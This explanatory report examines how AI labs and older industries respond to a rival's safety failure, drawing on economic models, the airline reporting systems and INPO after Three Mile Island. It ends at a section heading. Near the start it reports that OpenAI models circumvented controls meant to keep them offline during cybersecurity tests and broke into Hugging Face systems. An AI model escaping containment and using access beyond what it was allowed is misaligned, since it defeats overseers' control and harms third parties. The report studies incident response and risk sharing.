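# How AI labs respond to a rival's safety incident: shared risk or competitive opportunity

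## A rival's safety failure: what it costs, what it offers and how a firm can respond

AI companies compete for customers, staff and investment, but they also depend on the same public trust, answer to many of the same regulators and build their systems in similar ways. A safety failure at one company therefore affects the others. It may reveal a weakness they share or make the public and lawmakers more suspicious of all of them, but it may also send them the first company's customers. Scholars of economics and management have long studied this mixture of shared risk and competitive opportunity in older industries.

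On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an AI agent of unknown origin had broken into some of its systems (Willison, 2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that the agent was its own. OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had circumvented controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests. According to Fortune (2026), security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry pressed OpenAI to share what it had learned. Every competing developer had to decide whether to check if one of its own models might have escaped a test unnoticed in the same way, and what to say in the meantime.

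### Terms and possible responses

A *safety incident* is an event in which a product or system caused harm or acted outside the limits its maker set. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An event can be both. If a model leaves its test environment and damages nothing, that is an incident because the model went outside its limits, and it is also a near miss if serious damage was possible. Near misses can provide many of the same lessons as accidents with far less harm, but there is no victim to complain, and often only the company knows they happened.

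A *frontier lab* is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier systems as general-purpose, meaning they can perform a wide range of tasks, so a failure in one use of a model can raise doubts about all its other uses.

*Spillover* is the loss a firm suffers because a rival's failure lowers trust in the whole industry or brings new rules. In an example from Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), news of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products, including those of firms with no contamination. *Switching* is the gain a firm makes when customers leave the rival that failed.

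A lab that hears of a competitor's incident can search its own records for a similar failure that it missed at the time, which is called a *retrospective review*. Outsiders see nothing of the search until the lab publishes it. They can then judge how seriously the lab took the search by how many test sessions staff examined, over what period, by what method, and whom the lab warned about anything it found. The lab can also share its findings, either publicly or through a private channel with other developers. If it uses a private channel, outsiders may see only that the channel exists and perhaps, months later, that several labs have fixed the same flaw.

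A lab's silence is harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether the lab searched and found nothing, found something and hid it, or never looked.

The lab can instead compete on safety. *Differentiation* means telling the public that one's own product or conduct is safer than a rival's, in advertisements, sales documents and interviews that need not name anyone. *Disparagement* is differentiation that attacks the rival directly, naming it and alleging a fault.

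A lab can do several of these things at once. It may search its records, publish incidents of its own and then present that candor as a reason to trust it more than a competitor. Publication alone is therefore weak evidence of motive. A more useful test is whether another lab's engineers could fix something after reading the document. It would help them if it described the fault and how staff found it, rather than only stating a commitment to safety.

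### A worked example

In an invented example, labs A and B each earn 100. B has an incident, and public distrust cuts demand for both labs by 10%, which leaves each with 90. Then 15% of B's remaining revenue, or 13.5, moves to A. A ends at 103.5, a slight gain from B's failure. If A disparages B, 25% of B's remaining revenue moves instead, and A ends at 112.5.

| Situation | Lab A | Lab B | Together |
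|---|---|---|---|
| Before B's incident | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Demand falls 10%, no customers switch | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 15% of B's remaining revenue moves to A | 103.5 | 76.5 | 180 |
| A disparages B, and 25% moves | 112.5 | 67.5 | 180 |

The two labs together lose 20 however A behaves. Disparagement only moves another 9 from B to A.

A's gain of 9 from disparaging its rival may lead to a later loss. Suppose customers and reporters remember the boast, so that A loses 40 more from its own next incident than it otherwise would. Disparagement is then worthwhile only if A's chance of such an incident is below 9/40, or 22.5%. A lab that puts its chance at 15% gains 9 and expects to lose 6, so it attacks. If the extra loss is 80 instead of 40, the threshold drops to 11.25%. The same lab then expects to lose 12, so it does better to keep quiet.

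This gives A a selfish reason to search its records before it speaks. Just by searching its logs, A can find an incident that has already happened but gone unnoticed, whereas future incidents are partly a matter of luck.

The size of the spillover matters too. With 15% switching, A gains only if the general fall in demand stays below about 13%. If demand falls by 20%, A ends at 92 without disparagement and only gets back to 100 with disparagement. Real competitors have lost from a rival's failure. Barnett and King cite 1985 work by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors lost more on the stock market than the company that issued the recall.

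A might instead help B repair the damage. If their joint work held the fall in demand to 5%, with 15% switching as before, A would end at 109.25. That is more than A would get by staying silent, but less than it would initially get by disparaging B. However, disparaging B would add 40 to A's loss from its own next incident, so cooperation is better if A's chance of that incident exceeds about 8%.

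### What disclosure costs the firm that failed

Disclosure reduces B's revenue from 100 to 76.5. B would lose nothing if the incident stayed secret, but it might lose 50 (another invented figure) if it kept quiet and the truth came out later. On those numbers, silence looks better for B as long as the chance of discovery is under 47%. A near miss inside a lab's own network is much easier to hide than a break-in at another company, which has its own staff to notice the break-in and its own reasons to report it.

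Barnett and King examined 92 accidents at US chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. An accident with an average number of injuries, about 3.5, lowered the responsible firm's stock price by roughly 1.4% within five days, and an employee's death lowered it by another 2.6%. The damage has sometimes been worse in computer security. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, cite the online retailer Egghead.com, where a customer backlash after hackers broke into its systems in 2000 contributed to its eventual bankruptcy filing.

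Confidential reporting also has risks. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored center that collects reports of security flaws, of passing the company's information to third parties, including potential competitors. The company then cut ties with CERT.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 survey that asked whom companies notified after a security incident. About 48% of respondents answered "no one". Fewer than 10% notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a type of industry body that the US government had encouraged since 1998 for sharing this kind of information. The survey does not establish why, but firms have a clear incentive to stay silent, because disclosure hurts the firm that failed while much of the benefit goes to competitors and their customers.

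### Two models of sharing between rivals

Gordon and colleagues built a mathematical model of that problem. Two firms each protect a set of data. Firm 1 spends *x₁* on security and would lose *L₁* in a breach. Each firm shares some fraction *θ* of its security knowledge, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and firm 1 benefits from firm 2's spending only to the extent that firm 2 shares. Firm 1 therefore chooses its spending to minimize

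*P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁*

where *P₁* is its probability of a breach. More spending by firm 1, or more shared spending by firm 2, lowers that probability, though each further dollar helps less than the one before. Firm 1 stops when one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss. Firm 2 faces the same problem in reverse.

Suppose first that some outside body can enforce sharing at no cost. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. If two firms would each have spent $10 alone, and each must share half of what it knows, each spends about $6.67, because $6.67 plus half of the other's $6.67 makes $10. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less.

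Under more general assumptions, each firm's total expected cost still falls, but its security may rise or fall. In one numerical case, the firm cuts spending on its own defenses so much that its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, but people outside it might not be, because *L₁* covers only the firm's own loss and an AI incident can hurt people who never dealt with the lab.

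If the firms can choose how much to share, the whole gain disappears. In the only equilibrium, where neither firm would want to change its choice on its own, both share nothing. When firm 1 shares more, firm 2 spends less on its own security. Firm 2 then has less useful knowledge to share in return, and firm 1's costs rise.

Gordon and colleagues leave out competition by assuming that neither firm earns more when the other suffers a breach, and sharing still collapses. They point out that such a gain would be a further reason to withhold information. Their assumption is equivalent to setting switching to zero in the worked example.

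The proposed remedy is for the sharing body to charge each member for the losses other members actually suffer, and to pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses it would expect if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm then has a reason to minimize the combined cost. But the body must know every member's potential losses and how each member's spending affects its chance of a breach. This is hard to know for ordinary hacking, and harder still for AI failures that have few precedents.

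Gal-Or and Ghose add customers to the analysis. In their model, two firms with competing products first decide how much to invest in security and how much to share about their breaches, and then set their prices. A firm that shares more runs a greater risk of a leak, which may drive away both loyal customers, who buy from that firm or not at all, and switchers, who will go to the rival. When the rival shares more, the firm can hope to gain only the switchers, so its own openness hurts it more than its rival's openness helps it. Gal-Or and Ghose also include a benefit that Gordon and colleagues do not consider. Customers who know that the firms cooperate on security feel safer buying from either of them.

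Given that benefit, firms share some information voluntarily, and more sharing by one encourages more by the other. Sharing also increases as their products become closer substitutes, provided that one firm's security spending does not take too many customers from the other. This is because a firm that shares information strengthens demand for its rival's product, which lets the rival charge more. That eases the pressure on both firms to cut prices, which benefits them most when competition is fiercest. The firms still share less than would be best for society, because neither takes into account the full benefit to the other firm or to customers.

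The result depends on how customers react. If cooperation on security makes them more nervous, the equilibrium returns to no sharing. The incentive to share also weakens when shared knowledge lowers a rival's unit cost, since the rival can then undercut the firm that helped it.

Neither paper tests its model against data, and both concern attacks by outsiders, whereas an AI lab may also have to explain its own product's behavior. But they do show that the disagreement depends on how customers react to news that firms share information. Frontier labs sell fairly close substitutes, so if news that they exchange safety findings makes people more willing to buy from all of them, Gal-Or and Ghose's argument predicts a fair amount of voluntary sharing. If the news mainly draws attention to the danger, labs gain little from it, and customers' ability to switch gives them another reason to keep quiet.

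### The reputation commons

In a 2002 book chapter, *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*, King, Lenox and Barnett extend the idea of a commons to reputation. A commons is a resource, such as a fishery, that many people use and nobody controls. Each user keeps the whole gain from taking more, while all of them bear the damage. As Barnett and King restate the idea, reputation becomes a commons when observers can't judge each firm separately, so that one firm's actions change what they think of another. Every firm in the industry then has a stake in a reputation that any one of them can damage.

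One cause is that outsiders cannot see how well a particular plant prepares for accidents, so they treat a failure at one firm as information about the rest. Another is that penalizing every firm can be easier than identifying those at fault. The US government could not establish which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers, including careful ones, a fee to pay for the cleanup.

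On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example. The bill would require large developers, not just OpenAI, to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on a federal order. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the draft is dated July 13, before OpenAI or Hugging Face had said anything in public, so the breach did not prompt the bill.

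Barnett and King also found that after a chemical accident with an average number of injuries, other firms in the same branch of the industry lost about 0.15% of their stock price, and a further 0.83% if an employee had died. Each lost much less than the firm at fault, but many firms were affected, so the firm at fault may have borne only part of the total loss it caused. These figures are averages over very noisy data. The statistical models account for only 1% to 2% of the variation in stock returns, so the averages are a poor guide to how a single accident will affect a particular competitor.

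After a rival's safety failure, a firm can work with its rivals to protect their common reputation or try to show that it deserves a separate one. Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma (2008), in *Managing Industry Reputation*, call this a "dynamic tension" between collective and competitive strategies. Barnett and King use the economic theory of signals to set out what an industry program would need before membership could mark a firm as safer. Joining must be too burdensome for firms with worse records, a credible party (usually an outside auditor) must check compliance, and customers or other outsiders must be able to reward the firms that pass. A lab that only announces that it is safer than its competitor meets none of these conditions, and the competitor can make the same claim.

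## Airlines since 1974: how rivals came to share accident and near-miss reports

US airlines compete for passengers on the same routes, yet for decades their pilots have reported near misses to a shared system whose findings every competitor can read. The system was set up after a 1974 crash. A few weeks before that crash, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided crashing in the same way.

### TWA Flight 514

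On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was heading for Washington National Airport when strong crosswinds stopped landings there, so the crew diverted to Dulles. The plane was at 7,000 feet, about 44 nautical miles from Dulles, when a controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain concluded that the plane could descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only much closer to the runway. It struck a mountain in Virginia at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people aboard died.

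The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, found that the crew had relied on the controller not to clear them for the approach until they had passed all obstructions, while the controller had relied on them to follow the altitudes on their chart. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the chart's side view showed 1,800 feet but left out an earlier waypoint, Round Hill, and the higher minimums before it. The overhead view showed a minimum of 3,400 feet on one leg leading to Round Hill. The captain noticed that figure but decided it did not apply because his plane was not on that leg. Half an hour earlier, another airline's pilot had received a similar clearance, asked the controller about the minimum altitude and landed safely.

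About six weeks before the crash, a crew from a different airline had made the same mistake on the same approach, descending to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out. They realized only after landing that they had descended too early. They reported it through a program their airline had started in January 1974, which let pilots report safety problems anonymously and promised not to punish them. The airline asked several other pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly, so it saw no need to change its procedures or make recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. But it reminded its own crews that "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude.

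The NTSB did not name the airline, but *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), an anniversary issue of NASA's aviation safety bulletin, identifies it as United. The warning went slightly beyond United's own pilots, because a representative also contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles. The representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles from the airport and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. Flight 514 received its clearance 14 miles farther out.

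The Air Force and TWA had also warned the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach". In December 1970 the FAA had cautioned its controllers about a similar misunderstanding, but it canceled the notice the following June. TWA therefore knew that the wording was ambiguous, but there was no established channel for telling its pilots that a United crew had nearly flown into the ground at this airport.

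Neither account suggests that United held the story back to gain an advantage over TWA. But witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and asked for a system that would give them immunity. The NTSB called it "most unfortunate" that the October incident had not led to open reporting and a wider investigation at the time.

The NTSB could criticize the FAA openly because it does not regulate airlines or run air traffic control. Its inquiry was an *independent investigation*, meaning one by a body that does not run the system, sell it or punish its maker. The NTSB faulted the FAA for not resolving a confusion the agency had known about for several years. It also sent the FAA 14 recommendations but could not impose them.

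### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA announced a reporting program in the spring of 1975, but it was poorly suited to run one because it wrote the rules, punished people who broke them and employed the controllers whose instructions pilots might want to complain about. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency decided that it would get more information if NASA received the reports and kept the people in them anonymous. Under an agreement of August 1975, the FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and grants relief from penalties, while NASA sets its policies and runs it. ASRS began operating on April 15, 1976.

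Anyone can report an actual or potential hazard, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers. Suppose a pilot descends too early, as the United crew did, but lands safely. She fills in a form describing what happened, with her name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they send it to the FAA with her name still attached, and also to the Department of Justice for a crime or the NTSB for an accident.

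Otherwise they may contact her with questions. They then stamp the strip, send it back and keep no copy. They also delete anything else in the report that could identify her or others involved. The FAA's older *Advisory Circular 00-46D* gave 72 hours as the normal time for removing names.

The returned strip is her proof that she reported, and she may need it. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for her report and may not use it to punish anyone, but it might learn of the early descent from radar or from the controller. It can then still find that she broke a rule. It will not fine her or suspend her license, however, if she meets four conditions:

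- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent her report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she learned of it or should have.

This is a *safe harbor*, a rule that spares people some or all penalties if they report. Because it excludes accidents, it mainly encourages people to report near misses.

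NASA staff promptly report urgent hazards, without names, to the FAA and others who can act on them. They combine reports of the same event, sort them by type and put them in a public database. They also publish newsletters and hold monthly calls with aviation organizations. According to NASA, the Aviation Safety Reporting System processed more than 338,000 reports and issued more than 2,500 alerts in its first 20 years. One alert concerned ambiguous taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport, and another concerned a gyroscope failure in a Boeing 747's autopilot.

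The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached confidentiality under NASA's management of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). But the reports are a poor measure of how often something happens, because people choose whether to send them. In March 1996, airline pilots filed 1,815 of the 2,568 reports that ASRS received, and controllers filed only 83.

ASRS also spares an airline the difficult decision of whether to tell a rival about its own crew's mistake. A United crew could report its mistake to NASA, and TWA and every other airline could read the result.

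### How airlines pool their data

Airlines also run their own reporting programs, which the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees send reports to a committee of representatives from management, the union and safety regulators. Once the committee accepts a report, nobody can use it as a basis for discipline, and federal rules protect it from public disclosure. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, apparent crime, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate falsification. Controllers have a similar program, and another arrangement links pilots' and controllers' reports of the same event.

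In flight-data monitoring, an airline collects data from the recorders on its planes and looks for events such as collision-avoidance warnings. Because this does not depend on anyone deciding to report, the airline can find problems that the crew missed or preferred not to mention. A retrospective review at an AI lab works similarly.

Many airlines send both kinds of information to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a pooled database that the FAA supports. The MITRE Corporation, a third party, removes identifying details, combines the data and gives members summaries. An airline can compare itself with other carriers but does not get their raw records. This reduces the risk, central to Gal-Or and Ghose's model, that a leak will drive customers to a rival. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

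The confidentiality that reassures competing airlines also limits outsiders' access to the data. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB, the public's main independent investigator, can ask ASIAS only for information related to specific US airline accidents. The ASIAS Executive Board must approve each request, and the NTSB may not publish what it receives until the board has reviewed and approved it.

ASIAS also has practical limits. It analyzes patterns and does not evaluate individual events. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, told the NTSB that its data took three to six months to appear in the summaries. With that delay, ASIAS can reveal a trend but can't warn another crew about a hazard on an approach they will fly next week.

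The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, and uses accident and incident data to choose safety improvements for the whole industry. Its first target, set in the late 1990s, was to cut the fatality risk of US commercial aviation by 80% within ten years. The FAA later reported that the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. New aircraft and regulations also contributed, so the effect of the shared data cannot be determined from that figure.

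### Do airlines compete on safety?

People in aviation often say that airlines do not compete on safety. The economist Savage finds in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that this is mostly true of what airlines tell the public. In advertisements and press statements, they rarely even allude to how their safety records compare with their rivals'.

Economic theory predicts that competing airlines will differ in safety. If two airlines are equally safe and otherwise alike, passengers choose the cheaper one, and the airlines cut fares until neither makes a profit. If one becomes safer, it can charge more to the passengers who care most about safety and leave the others to its competitor, so both earn more.

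In Savage's model, a passenger has no preference between the two airlines when

*θ = (p₁ − p₂) / (S₁ − S₂)*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the fares of the safer and the less safe airline, *S₁* and *S₂* are the probabilities that a flight avoids a crash, and *θ* is the harm of being in a crash, as the passenger values it in money. Passengers with a higher *θ* choose the safer airline.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an airline charges $10 more than its rival and crashes once in 10 million flights, while the rival crashes twice. The difference in risk is one in 10 million, so the only passengers who would pay the extra $10 are those who know about the difference and put the harm of a crash above $100 million. Savage notes that statisticians usually cannot distinguish the safety records of similar airlines in the same region, and passengers have far less information. An airline that spends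 more on safety than its rivals therefore cannot expect passengers to notice or pay for it.

On this account, airlines stay quiet because safety claims don't sell tickets, which is a less reassuring reason than professional solidarity. Savage also discusses the fear that an airline could exploit passengers' ignorance by temporarily cutting safety while presenting itself as normal. He identifies at least two types of market in which airlines do compete openly over real or imagined safety differences.

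Airlines may gain when a competitor crashes, even if they rarely advertise their safety, and researchers have looked for such gains in share prices. A 1987 study by Chance and Ferris, which Havelaar summarizes in a student thesis, examined 49 crashes. After adjusting for wider market movements, the shares of the airline involved fell by an average of 1.2% on the day, and the largest fall was 11.4%. Shares tended to fall further when more people died. Chance and Ferris found no significant effect in the following days, and none on the industry as a whole.

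An industry average can hide gains and losses that cancel out, so Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, measured how much each airline's markets overlapped with those of the airline that had the crash. If passengers switch airlines, those serving the same markets should gain most, but if passengers become afraid of flying, even airlines with no overlap should lose. The model estimates this general loss separately from the gain that comes with greater overlap.

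In an invented example, the share price of an airline with no overlap falls 1%, that of an airline with 50% overlap stays the same, and that of an airline with complete overlap rises 1%. The average change is zero, even though two of the three prices moved. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both switching and spillover in data from 1978 to 1996.

The number of deaths also matters. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* reports that rival airlines' shares fell after large disasters but rose after crashes with few deaths. This finding fits the earlier worked example, in which a company gains from its rival's failure only if the general fall in demand is small enough. It also means rivals have the most to gain from less serious accidents.

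Share prices reflect what investors expect, and passengers may behave differently. In 1988, Borenstein and Zimmerman studied passenger demand directly and found that, before the US government deregulated the industry in 1978, demand for an airline fell little or not at all after a crash. They found only weak evidence of a fall after deregulation. If few passengers leave an airline after a crash, its competitors can gain few customers. A competitor that advertised the crash would also remind its own customers that planes can crash.

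An airline can, however, use a competitor's accident to warn its own pilots. After a 2013 crash in Birmingham, Alabama, in which another carrier's crew flew a working plane into the ground, United told its pilots not to assume that the same thing "could not happen at United". TravelPulse's *United Sends 'Brutally Honest' Warning to Pilots* quotes the memo, in which United used the accident to argue for better teamwork in the cockpit. The other carrier flew cargo, so United had no passengers to win from it. Still, United treated another company's crash as evidence about its own weaknesses.

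### Ignored warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, from which Flight 514 had diverted in 1974. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. PSA Airlines was operating the jet for American Airlines. The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the Potomac River and passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter at the route's 200-foot altitude limit over the eastern shore would have been only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

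In the days and weeks after the collision, ASIAS gave the NTSB counts of earlier close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. Investigators then found more evidence in other databases. The figures below come from the NTSB.

| Source | What it contained | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls | Airlines and ASIAS |
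| Controllers' voluntary reports, January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 reports of close calls | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| Aircraft position data, October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| FAA flight tracks, January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet on helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | FAA air traffic staff |
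| Army near-miss reports, October 2019 to February 2025 | 24 reports, none near the airport | Army |

Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near misses. The count includes cases where pilots could see each other and had agreed to keep apart, and it covers only 1.6% of commercial flights at the airport. The 348 encounters within 500 feet, an average of more than five a month, are harder to dismiss.

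ASIAS had noticed some risk near two bridges by tracking the cockpit warnings that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. But the equipment suppresses those warnings below 900 feet, so analysts could not see the same problem closer to the runway. On this measure the airport looked better than average, with 13.9 warnings per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationwide. A less urgent alert works at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record it in their monitoring data.

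The ASIAS pool also did not include the Army, even though military aircraft made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport between January 2024 and January 2025. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety either. FAA flight tracks later showed that 49% of the helicopters on the part of Route 4 that included the collision site had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

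Most other helicopter operators did not know they were setting off warnings in airliners. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes one operator that changed its procedures once it found out. This is a single case, but it suggests that some operators would have acted on information that others already held.

The FAA had the most information and the power to move the route. One of its automated systems flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, which includes the months after the collision. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, even though pilots and controllers reported close calls during those years. Homendy said the reviewers' judgments were subjective and focused mainly on whether anyone had broken a rule.

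Controllers at the airport had also identified the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or eliminating that section of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled never being told why their superiors did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark the riskiest places on helicopter pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground.

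Formal protection for people who report problems had not removed their fear of speaking up. In the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026), who heads the NTSB's safety data group, lists fear of retaliation for raising safety issues among the problems in the FAA's air traffic organization.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause included the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, its failure to review routes and available data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. Competition between airlines was not among these causes. The FAA both ran the airspace and judged the evidence on whether its own route was safe, and the NTSB came in with full authority only after people had died.

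The NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. It asked the FAA to define a "close proximity encounter" objectively and to publish a database of such events, which would let airlines, helicopter operators and outside researchers look for the same patterns. It also asked the FAA to tell everyone involved in a close call soon enough for them to investigate it. The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on March 14, 2025, six weeks after the collision. Controllers had suggested removing it after a near miss more than a decade earlier.

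## Nuclear and chemical companies since 1979: industry bodies formed after one firm's disaster

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, operators at another company's nuclear plant made much the same mistake without serious consequences. As with TWA Flight 514, the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

### Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor was made by Babcock & Wilcox. Pressure in the cooling system fell, but the water level in one tank rose. The operators apparently relied on the water level and interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes.

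Babcock & Wilcox investigated, and so did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memo that the same error could cause a very serious accident under other conditions, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), nobody sent them in the 13 months before the accident there.

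On March 28, 1979, equipment failed at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Pennsylvania. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission concluded that the event would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the cooling on, but it put much of the blame on poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on lessons from earlier accidents.

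The United States had 72 operating reactors at the time, and companies held permits to build another 92. All of them depended on public and political tolerance of nuclear power. Barnett and King cite 1983 research by Hill and Schneeweis, which found that electric utilities' shares fell as a group after the accident. They also quote the first chairman of the body the utilities then founded: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

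The utilities had little to gain from each other's failures. Households generally could not switch electricity companies, so a utility gained almost no customers to offset the spillover from another's accident. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), list this weak competition among the reasons that cooperation was easier for nuclear operators than for chemical companies. Cooperation would also be harder for frontier labs than for nuclear operators, because the labs' customers can leave.

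### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

In October 1979 the President's Commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* puts the founding slightly earlier, before the President's Commission had reported, which would mean the utilities did not wait for its recommendation.

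INPO is a nonprofit whose board consists of senior industry executives, mostly chief executives. In 2010 it covered 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, and inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. About a third were permanent staff, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for a single inspection and could not come from the utility under review.

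The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more on its report. It also watched operators respond to simulated problems, the Three Mile Island crew's weakest area. Inspectors on loan could take what they learned back to their own plants. INPO removed the plant's name and posted lessons of wider value on a private website for all operators. Such sharing could have brought a report on Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island.

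INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Every year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them the grades for all the sites. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a dinner with other guests, INPO announced only the plants with a 1. About 40% of sites had that grade, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4.

These executives could do something about a weak plant, for instance by lending it staff. One, quoted by Claims Journal (2010), said that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately."

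The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also charged less for sites that INPO rated higher, though it could only view the ratings, not keep copies. It required customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO, and the oil spill commission expected that if one did, the insurer's board would quickly discuss ending its coverage.

The NRC backed up this system with its own inspections and its power to order a plant to close. It also met INPO four times a year. INPO told the NRC about serious problems at particular sites but otherwise kept its assessments confidential, so people living near a plant could not find out its grade.

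Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe the poor state of nuclear safety before the accident and INPO's part in improving it. King and Lenox report that Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The oil spill commission noted that emergency reactor shutdowns had become much rarer and that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because there was no group of US plants outside it to compare with and the NRC oversaw the same plants.

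### Peach Bottom

Peer pressure was slow to work on Philadelphia Electric, a utility that resisted it. The company ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a committee of its board a history of the plant's problems, with dates. The company forwarded his letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the utility's chief executive. A year later they rated the plant 5. In March 1986 its operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. INPO could circulate lessons from events at other plants, but it relied on utilities to teach them to operators. Pate met privately with the company's two top executives and complained that they had not trained their operators on similar events.

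After an inspection in October 1986, INPO raised the grade to 4. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers the utility had hired to make the control room more professional. The engineers had first told the utility's management, without success.

Witnesses in the company's own investigation alleged that nearly all the control room operators had slept or been inattentive at some point. They also described video games, rubber-band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

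The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. In Pate's chronology, the contractors played a more direct role. INPO had been warning the company for more than two years, but the plant kept running, and INPO had just raised the plant's grade.

The company kept resisting after the shutdown. INPO formed a panel of five industry advisers at the company's request, but the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting them. In September 1987 INPO gave the plant another 5. When inspectors presented more findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about problems when he had just reorganized. The chief operating officer at first refused to let INPO see the company's investigation files.

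In his January 1988 letter, Pate blamed the corporate leadership and objected that only people at the plant had lost their jobs. He also asked the company to give copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials, including the chairman. The insurer could raise the company's premiums, and the NRC could keep the plant closed. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. According to the oil spill commission, the case established INPO's power within the industry.

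INPO's influence at Peach Bottom therefore depended heavily on other organizations. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, also persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific safety problems.

### Responsible Care

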